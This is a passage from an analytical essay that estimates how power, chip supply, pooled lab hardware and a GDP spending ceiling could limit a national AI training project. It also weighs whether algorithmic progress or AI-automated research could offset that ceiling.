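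Electricity is a small part of the cost. Even at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, Data Gravity finds that five years of power costs less than a fifth as much as buying and installing a GB300 rack. Connecting several gigawatts in time is harder and can cause long delays. Epoch AI judged that its national project would need 7.4 gigawatts, slightly more than New York City uses on average, and that new gas plants planned for 2027 could supply it.

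The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. The project would buy $586 billion of hardware, and at Epoch AI's later estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, the servers would need about 20 gigawatts. The lower figure assumes 40% utilisation, but chips running at 40% of their top speed still draw most of their maximum power. If a government could connect only 7.4 gigawatts, the project could buy more chips than it could power.

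Chip supply looks less restrictive over a longer period. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers could supply enough chips for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The central figure exceeds what 3% of US GDP would buy over three years. A project could therefore probably spend 1% of GDP on chips and have them working by 2030, but it might struggle to do so by 2028.

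### Pooling several companies' chips

A government could combine hardware that companies already own or rent to create a much larger project without new spending. Epoch AI estimates that this would multiply the computing power of the largest American project by four to five.

Epoch AI's later figures support a slightly smaller gain from combining laboratories. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the AI computing in operation worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. The laboratories inside Google and Meta had perhaps another 2.4 million, bringing the total for all five to around 6 million, three and a half times OpenAI's. By the 2026 table, combining the five would have been worth as much as spending 0.2% of US GDP a year for three years.

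The gain could be larger if the government also took over chips that cloud companies rent to other customers. But those customers would lose their service, and the laboratories would lose the revenue that pays for new chips. The hardware is also spread over many sites and includes several incompatible designs, so much of the software for a single run would have to be rewritten or adapted.

Pooling projects' computing gives a one-time increase, which saves more time when computing is growing slowly. If computing grows fivefold a year, a four- to fivefold increase saves about a year, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. Once spending had settled at a fixed share of GDP, the same increase would save about five years. Governments might therefore have more reason to merge projects after spending reaches that ceiling than before.

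By then, a government may gain less by pooling companies' computing, because market growth may already have concentrated much of it in two companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's triples. Their share would then reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

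### Two readings of a ceiling

If a spending ceiling is close, the next few years could matter more than the decades after them. AI capital spending is already about 3% of US GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the available chips, which they can't do indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that once they have most of the chips, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's AI capital spending every year. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* also forecasts slower growth in training computation, after the power of the leading training systems rose 160-fold in four years.

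If computation grows fivefold a year, getting from Grok 4's training run to the one that 1% of US GDP would buy takes less than four years. Another increase by the same factor would take about twenty years at 1.35 times a year. If the computation HLMI requires is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale, a project is more than five times as likely to reach it in a year before spending hits its ceiling as in a year after. In that case, safety research and rules for a race would be needed before spending levels off, and a project that hadn't built HLMI by then might have to wait a long time.

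The opposite reading is that better algorithms would soon make up for a ceiling. If they keep improving threefold a year, a project with a fixed budget could still do about four times as much each year. That depends mostly on whether algorithms could keep improving at that pace with less growth in computing for experiments. In the table, "effective computation" means computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

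| Situation | Growth in computation | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Time for a tenfold rise in effective computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 5 times a year | 3 times | 10 months |
| Fixed share, algorithms unaffected | 1.35 times | 3 times | 20 months |
| Fixed share, algorithms slow in proportion to computation | 1.35 times | 1.2 times | 4.6 years |
| Fixed share, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic research | 1.35 times | 9 times | 11 months |

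If AI systems took over enough research to double the pace of algorithmic progress, the ceiling would make almost no difference. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop AI systems from speeding up their own improvement, though it describes its methods as rough. The argument is stronger because the leading laboratories of 2020 found major improvements with a tiny fraction of the computing power their successors have, and a laboratory that reached the ceiling would keep all its chips.

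Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* argues instead that the need for real-world data and computing power for experiments will limit progress. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need ever larger experiments to find the next improvement. Whitfill and colleagues use a model with the same assumption, which rules out a takeoff driven by software alone.

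In a pilot study described by Bengio and colleagues, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that six years of AI progress would happen in two within the next few years. Superforecasters gave 8%.
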